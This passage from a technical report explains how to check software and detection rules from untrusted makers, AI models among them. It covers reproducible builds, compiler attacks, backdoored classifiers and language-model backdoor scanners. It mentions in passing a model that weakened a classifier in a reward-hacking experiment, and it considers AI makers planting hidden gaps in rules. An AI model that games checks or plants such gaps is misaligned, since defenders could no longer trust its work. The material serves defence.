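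3. **Rebuild independently.** Other people, on machines that the first builder does not control, repeat the build from the recorded inputs.
4. **Compare hashes.** If the hashes match, the programs are identical.

Some variation between builds is deliberate. Reproducible Builds (2026), the April report of the project that coordinates this work, describes Rust programs that embed random bytes at build time as a secret to defend against a type of overload attack. The secret is of little use if everyone downloads the same compiled program, because an attacker can download it too and read the bytes.

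Debian tests reproducibility in two ways. One system varies the build conditions, such as the order of files, to find packages whose output depends on them. The other, reproduce.debian.net, imitates the original build as closely as possible and compares the result with the file that users download. Only the second can reveal that someone tampered with an official package.

### Three rebuilders, one of whom disagrees

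Suppose a project merges patch A and publishes a program whose hash begins with 7c1e. Three volunteers rebuild the program from the source the maintainer reviewed. Two get 7c1e, and the third gets d409.

The hashes do not show how large the difference is, so the next step is to compare the files themselves with a tool such as diffoscope, which the Reproducible Builds project maintains. If the third program differs only in the eight bytes that hold the date, the third volunteer probably forgot to fix the clock, and all three programs should match once that volunteer corrects the mistake and rebuilds. If the published program and its two matches contain a block of instructions that the third program lacks, the majority may be wrong, because the first two volunteers may have used the same tampered tool as the project while the third used a clean copy.

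If all three volunteers had got d409, the project's own build server would have come under suspicion. Rebuilding Orion would have produced the same pattern. If the volunteers had got three different hashes, that would have shown only that the build was not yet reproducible.

A defender can automate part of this by installing only programs that at least *m* out of *n* rebuilders have reproduced. An attacker who has tampered with the official build must then control *m* rebuilders as well. To block a genuine security update, an attacker must make *n* − *m* + 1 rebuilders disagree or fail to report.

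| Matches required | Rebuilders needed to pass a tampered program | Rebuilders needed to block a genuine one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

Requiring every rebuilder to agree is the hardest rule to cheat, but one broken machine can then delay a patch. The project's June report, Reproducible Builds (2026), describes a demonstration for Debian called repro-threshold, which intercepts each package download and requires signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders before allowing installation. Installation also fails if any of the package's dependencies is not reproducible, so the check is practical only where nearly all packages are reproducible.

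### How much software people can reproduce

Debian is close to that point. By Levsen's figures, in May 2026 its next release, forky, could be reproduced for 97.2 per cent of the packages built for ordinary PC processors and 98.3 per cent of those that run on any processor. That month, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian must ship reproducible packages. Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the next release if nobody can reproduce it, and holds back an update if it makes a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers later added that the team would grant exceptions, and older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now.

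In Debian's current stable release, trixie, 95.6 per cent of ordinary PC packages were reproducible, but only 82.7 per cent of those in the security archive were. The security archive has few packages, and only 15 failed on PC processors, so the gap may not last. It still matters because these packages are the patches, which users install in a hurry.

Reproducibility varies widely among other package collections. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025) describes rebuilding 709,816 packages from Nix, a system that records each package's tools and components precisely. Over 99 per cent could still be built, and between 69 and 91 per cent were identical to the originals, depending on the year. PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, has no agreed way of doing reproducible builds, according to *What's missing to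 have reproducible builds on PyPI* (Cannon, 2026). *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, Sun and colleagues, 2026) covers 12,180 popular PyPI releases. One rebuilding tool matched 15.4 per cent of the published packages byte for byte and another matched 19.1 per cent, according to the July report from Reproducible Builds (2026).

Most of those mismatches are probably innocent. An earlier study cited in *No Snake Oil* found that dates stored in the package archives were the main cause. Dietrich and colleagues therefore wrote a program that ignores differences it can classify as harmless. Among rebuilds from equivalent source, it accepted 60.2 per cent of one tool's and 78.9 per cent of the other's. This makes the check usable much sooner, but the defender has to trust the program to classify differences correctly, which isn't necessary when the hashes are identical. Wheeler warns that it is extremely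 difficult to show that a difference has no effect when an adversary may have made it.

Builds also become harder to reproduce over time. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026), by Nanni, Malka and colleagues, describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, a collection of open-source Android apps, had previously reproduced. The team could build 83 per cent of them, and 94 per cent of those still matched, or about 78 per cent of the total. Most of the failures came from components that were no longer available. A defender who wants evidence from rebuilding should collect it soon after release, or keep copies of everything the build used.

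Making builds reproducible takes a lot of labor and computing. Debian has fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs since the work began, and Levsen counts about 47,000 bugs of all kinds in 12 years, or 11 a day. Many of the 47,000 were packages that had stopped building, which Debian would have wanted to know anyway. Rebuilding the packages also requires computers, and Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that Levsen had set up six more machines with 16 processor cores each. When Ladisa and colleagues surveyed 17 experts on software supply chains in 2022, 10 rated the usefulness of reproducible builds as very high, and 12 rated their cost as high.

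### A compiler that nobody can trust

The three volunteers in the example used the same compiler, as the method requires. If someone has tampered with that compiler, everyone who uses it will build the same harmful program and all the hashes will match.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, made this problem famous in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described it ten years earlier in a security evaluation for the US Air Force. It arises because programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles and use the existing version to compile the next.

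Thompson imagined a compiler with two hidden additions. One detects the source code of the login program and adds a backdoor while compiling it. The other detects the compiler's own source code and adds both additions to the new compiler. The attacker can then delete them from the source code. Anyone who compiles the clean source with the tampered compiler gets another tampered compiler, which can pass on the additions in the same way. Wheeler reports that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed, and that the compiler did not leave the laboratory.

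Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015). Few people could follow that advice, since it applies to the compiler, the operating system and the processor. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Zimmermann, 2026) shows that routine build tools other than the compiler can carry the same kind of attack, so checking the compiler alone is not enough.

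### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's answer, *diverse double-compiling*, uses a second compiler, T, to check a suspect compiler, A, whose published source code is s. Henry Spencer had proposed the idea in a short online post in 1998. In the simplest case, A is supposed to be the result of compiling s with A itself.

1. Compile s with T. The result, B, contains different machine code from A because a different compiler produced it. But if A is honest, B behaves in the same way, since both are translations of s.
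2. Compile s again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If c(s, X) stands for the result of compiling s with compiler X, the test is whether

c(s, c(s, T)) = A

An untampered A passes because A and B behave alike, so they produce the same output when they compile the same source. A tampered A contains something that is not in s. Because A never runs during the test, nothing can carry that addition into C, so C and A differ. If another version of the compiler produced A, the tester compiles that version's source in the first step instead.

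The argument needs four assumptions:

- T, the machines and the comparison tool contain nothing that would affect this particular test.
- T treats every feature of the language that s uses in the way that s expects.
- The tester controls all other inputs that affect the output, such as compiler settings.
- The compiler described by s is deterministic, which means that it always gives the same output for the same input.

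The first assumption allows T to be slow, buggy or even malicious, as long as it does not contain a trick aimed at A. To go undetected, an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers and make the two tricks agree. Wheeler suggests using a T that is older than A and unrelated to it, because T's developers could hardly have prepared for a compiler that did not yet exist. The tester should then get T from original disks if possible, since an attacker could have altered a copy on the internet. Unlike the shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson found, a hidden trick aimed at one compiler is unlikely to appear in another by accident.

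A mismatch does not prove sabotage. When Wheeler first tried the method, on a small C compiler called tcc, two problems in how tcc handled numbers had to be dealt with before the results matched. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), adds a formal proof and three more demonstrations. One detected a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, and another covered GCC, a large compiler in industrial use. The dissertation also recommends first checking that A can reproduce itself from s. Wheeler found that this check often fails because many organisations do not record everything that went into a build. Passing it does not rule out tampering, since Thompson's tampered compiler would pass.

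### Building up from almost nothing

*Bootstrappable builds* deal with the same problem by removing the old compiler. The builder starts with a compiled program small enough for a person to examine and uses it to build a slightly more capable tool from source. That tool builds another, and so on up to a modern compiler. Since 2022 the Linux distribution Guix has been able to start from a 357-byte program.

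Bootstrapping requires a long chain of obsolete software. GCC 4.7, for example, is the last version of GCC that tcc can compile, so builders have to compile it first and use it to build newer versions. They sometimes also have to adapt old compilers to processors newer than the compilers themselves. The chain also has to run on an existing operating system and processor, either of which could in principle interfere with the build. Bootstrapping reduces the amount of compiled code that a defender has to trust without examining, while diverse double-compiling is more convenient for checking a compiler that is already in use.

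### Provenance records

Most projects use an easier method, the *provenance record*, if they use any. This is a statement, usually signed by the service that built the program, that gives the program's hash, its source version and the build instructions. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used standard for these records. Its first level requires a record, the second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third requires that service to isolate builds so that one cannot interfere with another or forge a record. Tools such as in-toto and Sigstore help people make, sign and check the records.

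A record requires only one build instead of several, and works even if the build is not reproducible. It would expose patch E if the project had used an honest build service, because the record would show different source code from the version the maintainer approved. Cannon notes that if the record includes the tools and somebody later discovers that one was compromised, users can look up which programs it helped to build.

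But the user has to trust the build service. In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders swapped a source file after the build had begun, so a provenance record could have named the correct version of the source and carried a valid signature. The June report from Reproducible Builds summarises work by Bastin and Galowicz, who built the same program on GitHub and on a German government platform and compared the hashes. They argue that this protects against tampering during the build better than provenance alone.

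In the same report, Muto and Suzaki make the opposite complaint, that a rebuild can faithfully repeat a process that used the wrong tools and nobody will notice. They propose recording which files the build actually opened. The two methods complement each other because a record lists what went into a build, and an independent rebuild tests whether those inputs produce the program. If a project can use only one, a record from a well-isolated service is a reasonable start for routine software, but it is weak evidence if the service is under suspicion.

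### The Huawei evaluation centre

Britain spent years trying to check programs from a supplier it did not trust. Its telephone companies used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and the government worried that the Chinese state might interfere with it. From 2010, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) examined the products, including their source code. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes the centre as belonging to Huawei's British subsidiary. The board, led by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), supervised the centre's work for the government.

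The NCSC wanted *binary equivalence*, which Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quotes as an aim for the centre to show routinely that the program installed in British networks matched one built from the source code it held. Without that check, Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* explains, Huawei could have submitted a clean version for review and installed another. The board found that it could not properly verify the match. It also found that the same model of equipment could run different builds in different parts of a network, so a match in one installation did not establish a match in the others.

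The 2019 report described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering, according to Skadden's *UK government issues report on Huawei* (2019), a law firm's summary. It did not attribute them to Chinese state interference. Because of the poor engineering, the centre could neither find a planted difference between the examined source and the installed programs nor rule one out, which is the uncertainty a dishonest supplier would have wanted. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* argued that the discovery of these problems showed the centre was working properly. The discovery does support that claim, but it did not make the installed programs any easier to verify.

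Two years later the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported progress on binary equivalence during 2020, but no overall improvement towards the quality the NCSC expected. The government had already decided, in July 2020, to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027. It gave the reason that new US sanctions would force Huawei to change its suppliers and make its products harder to assess.

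The centre had the source code, specialist staff and a supplier with a strong commercial reason to cooperate, but Debian's volunteers have arguably got further because they can change a build process themselves when it gives inconsistent results. The centre had to wait for Huawei to change it. A buyer who intends to check an untrusted supplier's programs should therefore demand a reproducible build before signing the contract, while the supplier still has to win the business.

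### What a matching hash leaves open

Malicious source code can be built as reproducibly as any other. If a reviewer has missed the loosened administrator login in patch D, every rebuilder will produce the same program with that flaw in it. Levsen describes reproducible builds as an important building block for supply-chain security and nothing more.

The result also depends on which copy of the source is rebuilt. Rebuilding xz from its release archive would have reproduced the backdoored library, with a matching hash. Rebuilding it from the public repository would have produced a different library, and the mismatch might have led someone to investigate.

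For many packages, it is hard even to establish which version of the repository a release came from. The July report from Reproducible Builds summarises a study by Li, Jiang and colleagues of 2,984 Python packages. Looking for a matching version label seemed to work for 85 per cent of them. Auditing the rest would have meant searching more than 10.3 million recorded changes, but comparing file contents instead reduced the total to under 65,000. Debian has a service called Debaudit, which checks whether its source packages are faithful to the code they are supposed to come from, according to a copy of the Reproducible Builds project's March report on longform.social.

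A model may well write different patches when asked twice for the same fix, but this does no harm because the reviewer approves one of them. The maintainer should record the hash of the source that includes the approved patch, and the rebuilders should start from that source. If the build uses a model to generate code, the maintainer should save that code in the repository and have it reviewed like the rest. Otherwise, each rebuild may compile different code that no one has reviewed.

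An AI agent that writes patches should also have no access to the build server or the signing key, since either would let it change the program after the review. It could still do some of the tedious work of making old software reproducible. Anyone can check the result without trusting the agent by building the program twice and comparing the outputs, but the agent's changes to the build scripts need the same line-by-line reading as any other patch.

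## Whether a detection rule has a hidden gap

Careful reading can expose harmful code in a patch, but a detection rule with a hidden gap contains no such code, because the flaw is something the rule fails to detect. A DNA manufacturer's screening tool would have this kind of gap if it ignored one class of dangerous sequence. So would the classifier that a model weakened in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment.

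### Misses and false alarms

A *false alarm* occurs when a rule flags something harmless, and a *miss* occurs when it fails to flag something harmful. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the rule misses.

Some rules are short enough for a reader to predict both kinds of error. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, print one from SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules in Sigma, a text format for describing suspicious entries in computer logs. It looks for anyone using a Windows program called certutil to encode a file, as an intruder might do before sending stolen data out. In plain words, it raises an alert if

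(the program's name is certutil.exe OR its original name is CertUtil.exe) AND the command contains "-encode"

The rule raises a false alarm when an administrator encodes a file for legitimate reasons. Anyone who reads the rule can work out that it will also miss an intruder who encodes the file with a different program.

A learned classifier is much harder to check by reading. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) tested one made of decision trees fitted to labelled Windows programs. It takes in features such as a file's size, how often each byte value occurs and which functions the file imports, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The researchers set it to flag any file scoring above 0.983. It gave 0.36 to a sample from the fynloski malware family, which first appeared four months after the training data ended, and so did not flag it. Nothing in the trees refers to fynloski, and a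 reviewer could not have found this miss by reading them.

Defenders learn about false alarms because somebody has to deal with each one, but a miss produces no alert. Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* that defenders very rarely count misses in practice, since they do not know what they failed to see. This imbalance puts steady pressure on rule writers to flag less. One security centre that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01 per cent were real attacks.

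### Gaps that honest maintainers leave

When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainer usually adds an exclusion, a condition under which the rule raises no alert. For example, one Sigma rule flags programs that read the memory of the Windows process LSASS, where intruders look for passwords. In November 2021, a maintainer made a one-line edit that added a file path to its exclusions, because the program at that path kept triggering the rule.

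Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced such changes through 8,234 revisions over nine years of SigmaHQ's history. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 per cent of exclusions are still in force three years after being added. Maintainers were no quicker to remove an exclusion when its rule was the only one in the collection covering a particular attack technique, and 84 of the 329 techniques have only one rule. Of the exclusions based on a file path, 64.1 per cent apply to any program with a suitable name, so an intruder needs no special rights to benefit from them.

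Most of these edits were probably sensible when somebody made them. But a planted exclusion would look like more than a thousand others made in good faith, so a reviewer cannot treat an exclusion as suspicious merely because it is there. The reviewer can ask what false alarm prompted it, whether a narrower condition would have been enough, and when somebody will look at it again. SigmaHQ's rules don't include a date for that next review. If there are too many exclusions to review, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest starting with those that are both broad and easy for an intruder to satisfy.

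### What random testing can find

Suppose that a rule has a gap covering a share *p* of harmful cases, and that a tester draws *n* harmful cases at random. The chance that none of them falls in the gap is

(1 − p)^n

If the gap covers 1 per cent of cases, 300 tests have about a 5 per cent chance of missing it. If it covers 0.01 per cent, 300 tests have a 97 per cent chance of missing it, and the tester needs about 30,000 to bring that down to 5 per cent. As a rule of thumb, a tester needs 3/*p* tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap that covers a fraction *p* of cases.

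Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that a case in the gap will stand out, and real detectors miss many cases for ordinary reasons. In one test by Saul and colleagues, AI-written rules caught 93.9 per cent of 589 malware samples from 2026 and missed about 36. A planted gap covering 1 per cent of the samples would have added about six misses, and a tester who looked only at the total would have noticed nothing odd. The tester has to look for what the misses have in common. When Saul and colleagues did this with an earlier set of samples, they found an innocent explanation for most of the misses. The rules worked from records of what each program did in a *sandbox*, an isolated test machine, and these programs had done little there, often because they had crashed or detected the sandbox.

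The formula fails when the maker hid the gap deliberately, because *p* is the gap's share of the cases the tester draws from, which may not resemble the cases an attacker will send. If the test collection contains no cases from the gap, *p* is zero and no number of tests will reveal the gap. An attacker who knows the gap can send only cases inside it, and the rule would miss all of them even if its measured miss rate were close to zero.

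### AI-written rules in 2025 and 2026

AI models can now write correctly formed rules, but the rules often catch the wrong things. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues asked ten experts to judge AI-written rules for Snort and Suricata, two systems that inspect network traffic. The experts found the rules only partly usable, mainly because they were not specific enough, and found faulty logic in 12 per cent of cases. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025) covers rules in the YARA and Semgrep formats, which describe patterns in files and source code. When a model wrote these rules unaided, they caught 56.8 per cent of the malicious packages, and 62.9 per cent of what they flagged was malicious.

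In *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft researchers staged real attacks on Linux machines and cloud systems, recorded the logs, and had AI agents write detection rules from published threat reports. They compared 16 model configurations on 50 such tasks. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 out of 1, which includes credit for intermediate steps such as finding the relevant report. Its rules earned 0.372 of a possible 0.65. Developers have released much stronger models since, so these scores are probably out of date, but testing rules on recorded attacks is still a good method.

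The largest of these evaluations shows more clearly which errors the usual checks can find. Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *RuleAutoPilot*, built a system that writes Suricata rules from recordings of malware's network traffic, and tried it on 1,296 recordings from 192 malware families. Each rule has to pass three checks:

1. Suricata can load it.
2. It raises an alert on the recording it came from.
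3. It stays silent on a collection of harmless traffic.

If a rule fails, an AI agent gets up to three attempts to repair it. The researchers then ran the remaining rules and a set of expert-written ones on the same recordings and compared the alerts. The checks raised the match with the experts' rules from 0.443 to 0.539, where 1 is perfect, and cut false alarms from 0.128 to 0.006 per cent of harmless recordings. The second check produced nearly all of the improvement in the match. On a subset of 200 recordings, replacing the small open model with Claude Opus 5 raised the score from 0.524 to 0.656.

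None of the three checks tests whether a rule misses attacks outside its own recording. A rule that recognised only that recording would pass them all, just as patch B passed the test with 200 letter As. The researchers therefore replayed the rules on other samples from the same malware families. These rules scored 0.67, and the experts' rules scored 0.75. But the experts' rules also defined which traffic counted as malicious, so the score would not have shown a gap that both sets shared. Ur Rehman and colleagues assumed that rules are written in a trusted environment and left out attackers who adapt to them, so their results provide little evidence about rules from a dishonest maker.

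Under some scoring methods, a rule can even score higher because it misses attacks. Bertiger and colleagues at Sublime Security, an email security company, tested the company's own AI rule writer. They removed 11 human-written rules, one at a time, from the AI's reference material. Each time, they gave the AI one malicious email that the missing rule would have caught and asked for a new rule. They ran both the human-written and AI-written rules on about 45,000 emails. The score averages the share of a rule's flagged emails that are malicious and the share that are both malicious and caught by no other rule.

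| Target of the rule | Human rule: malicious / harmless emails flagged | AI rule: malicious / harmless emails flagged | Human score | AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake voicemail notices | 304 / 40 | 6 / 0 | 0.826 | 0.917 |
| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 / 1 | 35 / 0 | 0.754 | 0.557 |
| Impersonation of Coinbase | 33 / 2 | 116 / 16 | 0.914 | 0.723 |
| All 11 rules together | 3,345 / 66 | 740 / 16 | | |

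The AI's voicemail rule caught 6 malicious emails where the human rule caught 304, but it got the higher score because the score does not count misses. Overall, about 98 per cent of what each set of rules flagged was malicious, so a defender who looked only at that figure would think the two sets equally good. Bertiger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the AI, because it saw a single email while the human rule writers drew on a large collection. The AI's narrow rules therefore seem to result from the task, not from any intent, but a saboteur's narrow rule could produce the same numbers.

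### Looking for a gap that the maker chose

A defender who suspects the maker needs test cases from a source that the maker can neither control nor predict. New cases are useful because no model can have seen them in training. For their 2026 test, Saul and colleagues collected malware that first appeared more than a year after the rule-writing model's training data ended. They also drew in turn from each of 520 malware families instead of sampling at random. When every family supplies an equal share, a gap covering one whole family makes up about 0.2 per cent of the test, even if that family accounts for only 0.01 per cent of malware in circulation. The tester then needs about 1,600 samples, instead of 30,000, to have a good chance of hitting the gap. Sampling this way works only for categories that the tester has thought of. The rules also do worse on new families. In the main experiment,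 rules backed by a model's second opinion missed 3 to 7 per cent of malware from known families each month, and between 5 and 26 per cent from new ones.

When a new rule replaces an old one, the defender can run both on the same live traffic and review every case that only the old rule flags. Nobody has to label the traffic beforehand, because the defender reviews only these differences. For the voicemail rules, this comparison would have found at least 298 malicious emails that the AI's version let through. It cannot reveal a gap that both rules share, or one that would only let through attacks nobody has used yet.

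Readable rules also help, if people read them. The AI in Saul and colleagues' study wrote 13,998 short rules, each describing some suspicious behaviour, and 8,648 passed the automatic checks. An analyst can understand any one of these but won't read them all, and reading them one by one wouldn't show which behaviours they all miss. It is more practical to start from a list of known attack techniques and look for at least one rule that covers each. The labels that link rules to techniques need checking too, because in SigmaHQ the rule writers assign them and nobody verifies them. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found one rule labelled with an entirely different behaviour.

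Overlapping rules from different makers are the strongest protection, because a saboteur would have to leave the same gap in all of them. Trident takes a majority vote among the decision trees, the behaviour rules and a language model's own verdict. It caught 96.4 per cent of malware, compared with 93.6 per cent for the trees alone, with a false-alarm rate of 0.03 per cent. The methods complement each other because the trees perform poorly on new malware families, while the rules perform poorly on programs that do little in the sandbox.

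Trident's vote, however, protects less well against a dishonest maker than it appears to, because Google's Gemini both wrote the rules and gives the language model's verdict, which makes up two of the three votes. If someone had manipulated Gemini to ignore a certain class of malware, it could outvote the trees. A defender could instead investigate anything that any one detector flags. This would stop a single maker from overriding the other detectors, but it would bring back more false alarms.

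### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these checks test for a gap that covers some recognisable class of cases. A learned classifier can have a worse defect, a backdoor that lets whoever holds a secret key choose the classifier's answer by slightly changing almost any input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such a backdoor can be impossible to detect in practice. The result has two versions.

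The more general one applies to any classifier and to a tester who can submit inputs and see the answers but cannot look inside. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe. A dishonest maker can then produce a backdoored version of the classifier, and no efficient tester without the secret key can find even one input on which it differs from the original. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The backdoored version is just as accurate on ordinary data, so a good score on held-out samples is no evidence against this kind of backdoor.

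In the other version, the tester has full access to the classifier, including its internal numbers and training data, and still cannot find the backdoor efficiently. The proof covers only two fairly simple training methods, and it assumes that it is hard to solve certain mathematical problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and to find a hidden cluster in a random network. Whether the proof extends to other popular training methods was left open.

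The theorem shows that such backdoors can exist, but not whether, or how often, anyone has planted one in a working malware detector. If an untrusted maker trained the classifier, a defender cannot rule out a backdoor by testing. The defender can train the classifier independently, or limit the damage by not relying on it alone.

Another option may be to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The paper starts from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, and somebody has tampered with its answer for 27 + 45. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 27 + 60, which gives 87, and 45 − 60, which gives 85 because counting back from 0 continues at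 99. The user then asks for 87 + 85, which gives 72. This is the right answer to 27 + 45, and the program was never given that pair. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, as long as the program is right on most inputs.

The trick works because addition's simple structure lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The 2024 paper extends it to classification and prediction, but only where the true answers nearly follow a simple rule, such as a linear formula, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. This assumption is about the true answers, not the suspect model, so a dishonest maker cannot break it. The boundary between malware and ordinary software is probably not that simple, so the method is some way from protecting a real detector.

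Whether a defender can detect a backdoor also depends on how it was planted. Attackers often plant one by poisoning the training data with wrongly labelled examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor planted only through labels cannot have cryptographic protection. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from a set of labelled examples, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training to recognise it too. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof.

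This is reassuring if the defender suspects that a third party poisoned an honest developer's data. It does not help against a developer who can alter the model directly, which is the situation the 2022 theorem describes. The defender also needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and getting them may be the hardest part.

### Scanners for backdoored models

AI models increasingly write detection rules and sometimes act as detectors themselves. In 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models. It relies on three tendencies that Microsoft's researchers observed in models they had poisoned. A trigger phrase draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, the model can be made to repeat parts of the poisoned training data, and part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to produce text it has memorised,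 picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them as possible triggers. Microsoft says the scanner worked on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, with few false alarms and without prior knowledge of the backdoor.

Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several and does not claim that a clean scan means a model is safe. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that customers reach only over the internet. It works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code in many different ways is harder to find, and the same is presumably true of one that makes a model write detection rules with hidden gaps.

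*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) later tested the premise that a poisoned model will reveal its trigger if it produces enough text. The test used a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment did not test Microsoft's whole scanner, but it suggests that a trigger made of a topic and a tone is much harder to recover than a fixed phrase.

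### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 a CrowdStrike update containing a faulty detection rule crashed Windows computers around the world. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's figure of about 8.5 million machines, which was less than 1 per cent of those running Windows but included machines at hospitals and airlines. No attacker was involved. The program meant to catch faulty rules had approved this one.

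CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs partly in the Windows kernel, where it can monitor everything that happens on the machine and where a serious error crashes the whole machine. The company sends the sensor new detection rules as data files, without changing its code. The sensor's Content Interpreter compares the rules with what the computer is doing. A separate program, the Content Validator, checks the files before release.

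According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the problem began in February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a new type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition of this rule type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

Several rounds of testing did not expose the mismatch. The automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, all of which had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard accepts any value, so the interpreter did not need to read the missing value. The new type also passed a stress test in March. The first rule of this type and three more in April worked on customers' machines because they too had a wildcard in that field.

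One of two new rules released on 19 July required a particular value in field 21. The rule passed validation because the validator was written for a sensor that supplied 21 values, but the sensor supplied only 20. When the interpreter tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. This is the same kind of mistake as the unchecked name in the five-patch example, except that the program read outside its permitted memory instead of writing there. By 29 July, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows sensors were back online.

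CrowdStrike (2024) said it had released the rules based on the March tests, the earlier successful releases and its trust in the validator. None of these was evidence about field 21. A million more tests with a wildcard would also have passed, because the cases CrowdStrike drew from never included the faulty one. The validator was not an independent check either, because it compared each rule with the same definitions file that the engineers' rule-writing tool relied on. The rule therefore passed validation even though both it and the validator were wrong about the sensor.

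CrowdStrike's fixes addressed each of these failures. Its build tools now count the fields when they compile the sensor, and the interpreter no longer reads past the end of a list. Tests must try a specific value in every field. The validator now rejects rules that need more values than the sensor supplies, and the company now tests every new rule, not just the first of its type. It also introduced staged releases and hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

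A defender who relies on an automatic checker for AI-written rules can test the checker by giving it rules with known faults and counting how many it rejects. To test whether it catches gaps, the defender can take a working rule, change it so that it no longer detects one class of attack, and run the checker on it. If the checker approves the damaged rule, its approval of the AI's rules is not evidence that they cover that class.

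## What a machine-checked proof can settle

A mathematical proof can cover every input a program could receive, while a test covers only one. If every step of the proof follows from earlier ones by an agreed rule, the conclusion holds even if the author is dishonest, and a small program called a *proof checker* can confirm the steps. A defender could therefore ask an untrusted AI for a proof with each patch, and turn down any patch whose proof the checker rejects.

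### Proof-carrying code

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how to do this for compiled programs:

1. The user publishes a *safety policy*, which states exactly what a program may do, such as which parts of memory it may read.
2. The maker compiles the program, proves that it obeys the policy, and attaches the proof.
3. The user's own software reads the compiled program and derives a formula, the *verification condition*. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
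4. A proof checker on the user's machine tests whether the attached proof is a valid proof of that formula. If it isn't, the user rejects the program.
5. The user runs the program as often as necessary without checking it again.

The user's software derives the formula to be proved, so the maker cannot get a program accepted by proving something easier. If somebody alters the program or the proof on the way to the user, either the check fails or the altered program also obeys the policy. The signature on SolarWinds' updates gave customers no such assurance. The proof is about the compiled program, so the user doesn't have to trust the maker's compiler.

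A basic version of Necula's checker takes only a couple of pages of code, so people can examine it thoroughly. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, an earlier paper by Necula and Lee, applied the method to programs that run inside an operating system's kernel. Small programs for selecting network packets, written directly in machine code, ran ten times as fast as equivalents in a restricted language that the kernel had to interpret. Finding the proofs was the hard part, and Necula thought the approach unlikely to work for programs of realistic size unless compilers could produce the proofs.

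### A proof for the 64-byte example

In the program that copies a user's name into 64 bytes of memory, the property to prove is that no name, whatever its length, makes the program write outside those 64 bytes. Let b be the address of the first byte, and let W(x) be the set of addresses the program writes to while copying the name x. The property is then

for every name x and every address a in W(x): b ≤ a ≤ b + 63

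Patch A has a short proof. Copying a name of n bytes writes to addresses b through b + n − 1. The patched program copies a name only if n is at most 64, so the last address is at most b + 63. Patch B, which blocks only the name made of 200 As, has no valid proof, because a name of 201 bytes writes up to address b + 200.

### Whether a short proof exists

Proof-carrying code is attractive because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and the code's maker has to find it. This helps the defender only if a reasonably short proof exists, the specification covers every harm that matters, and the checker accepts only valid proofs.

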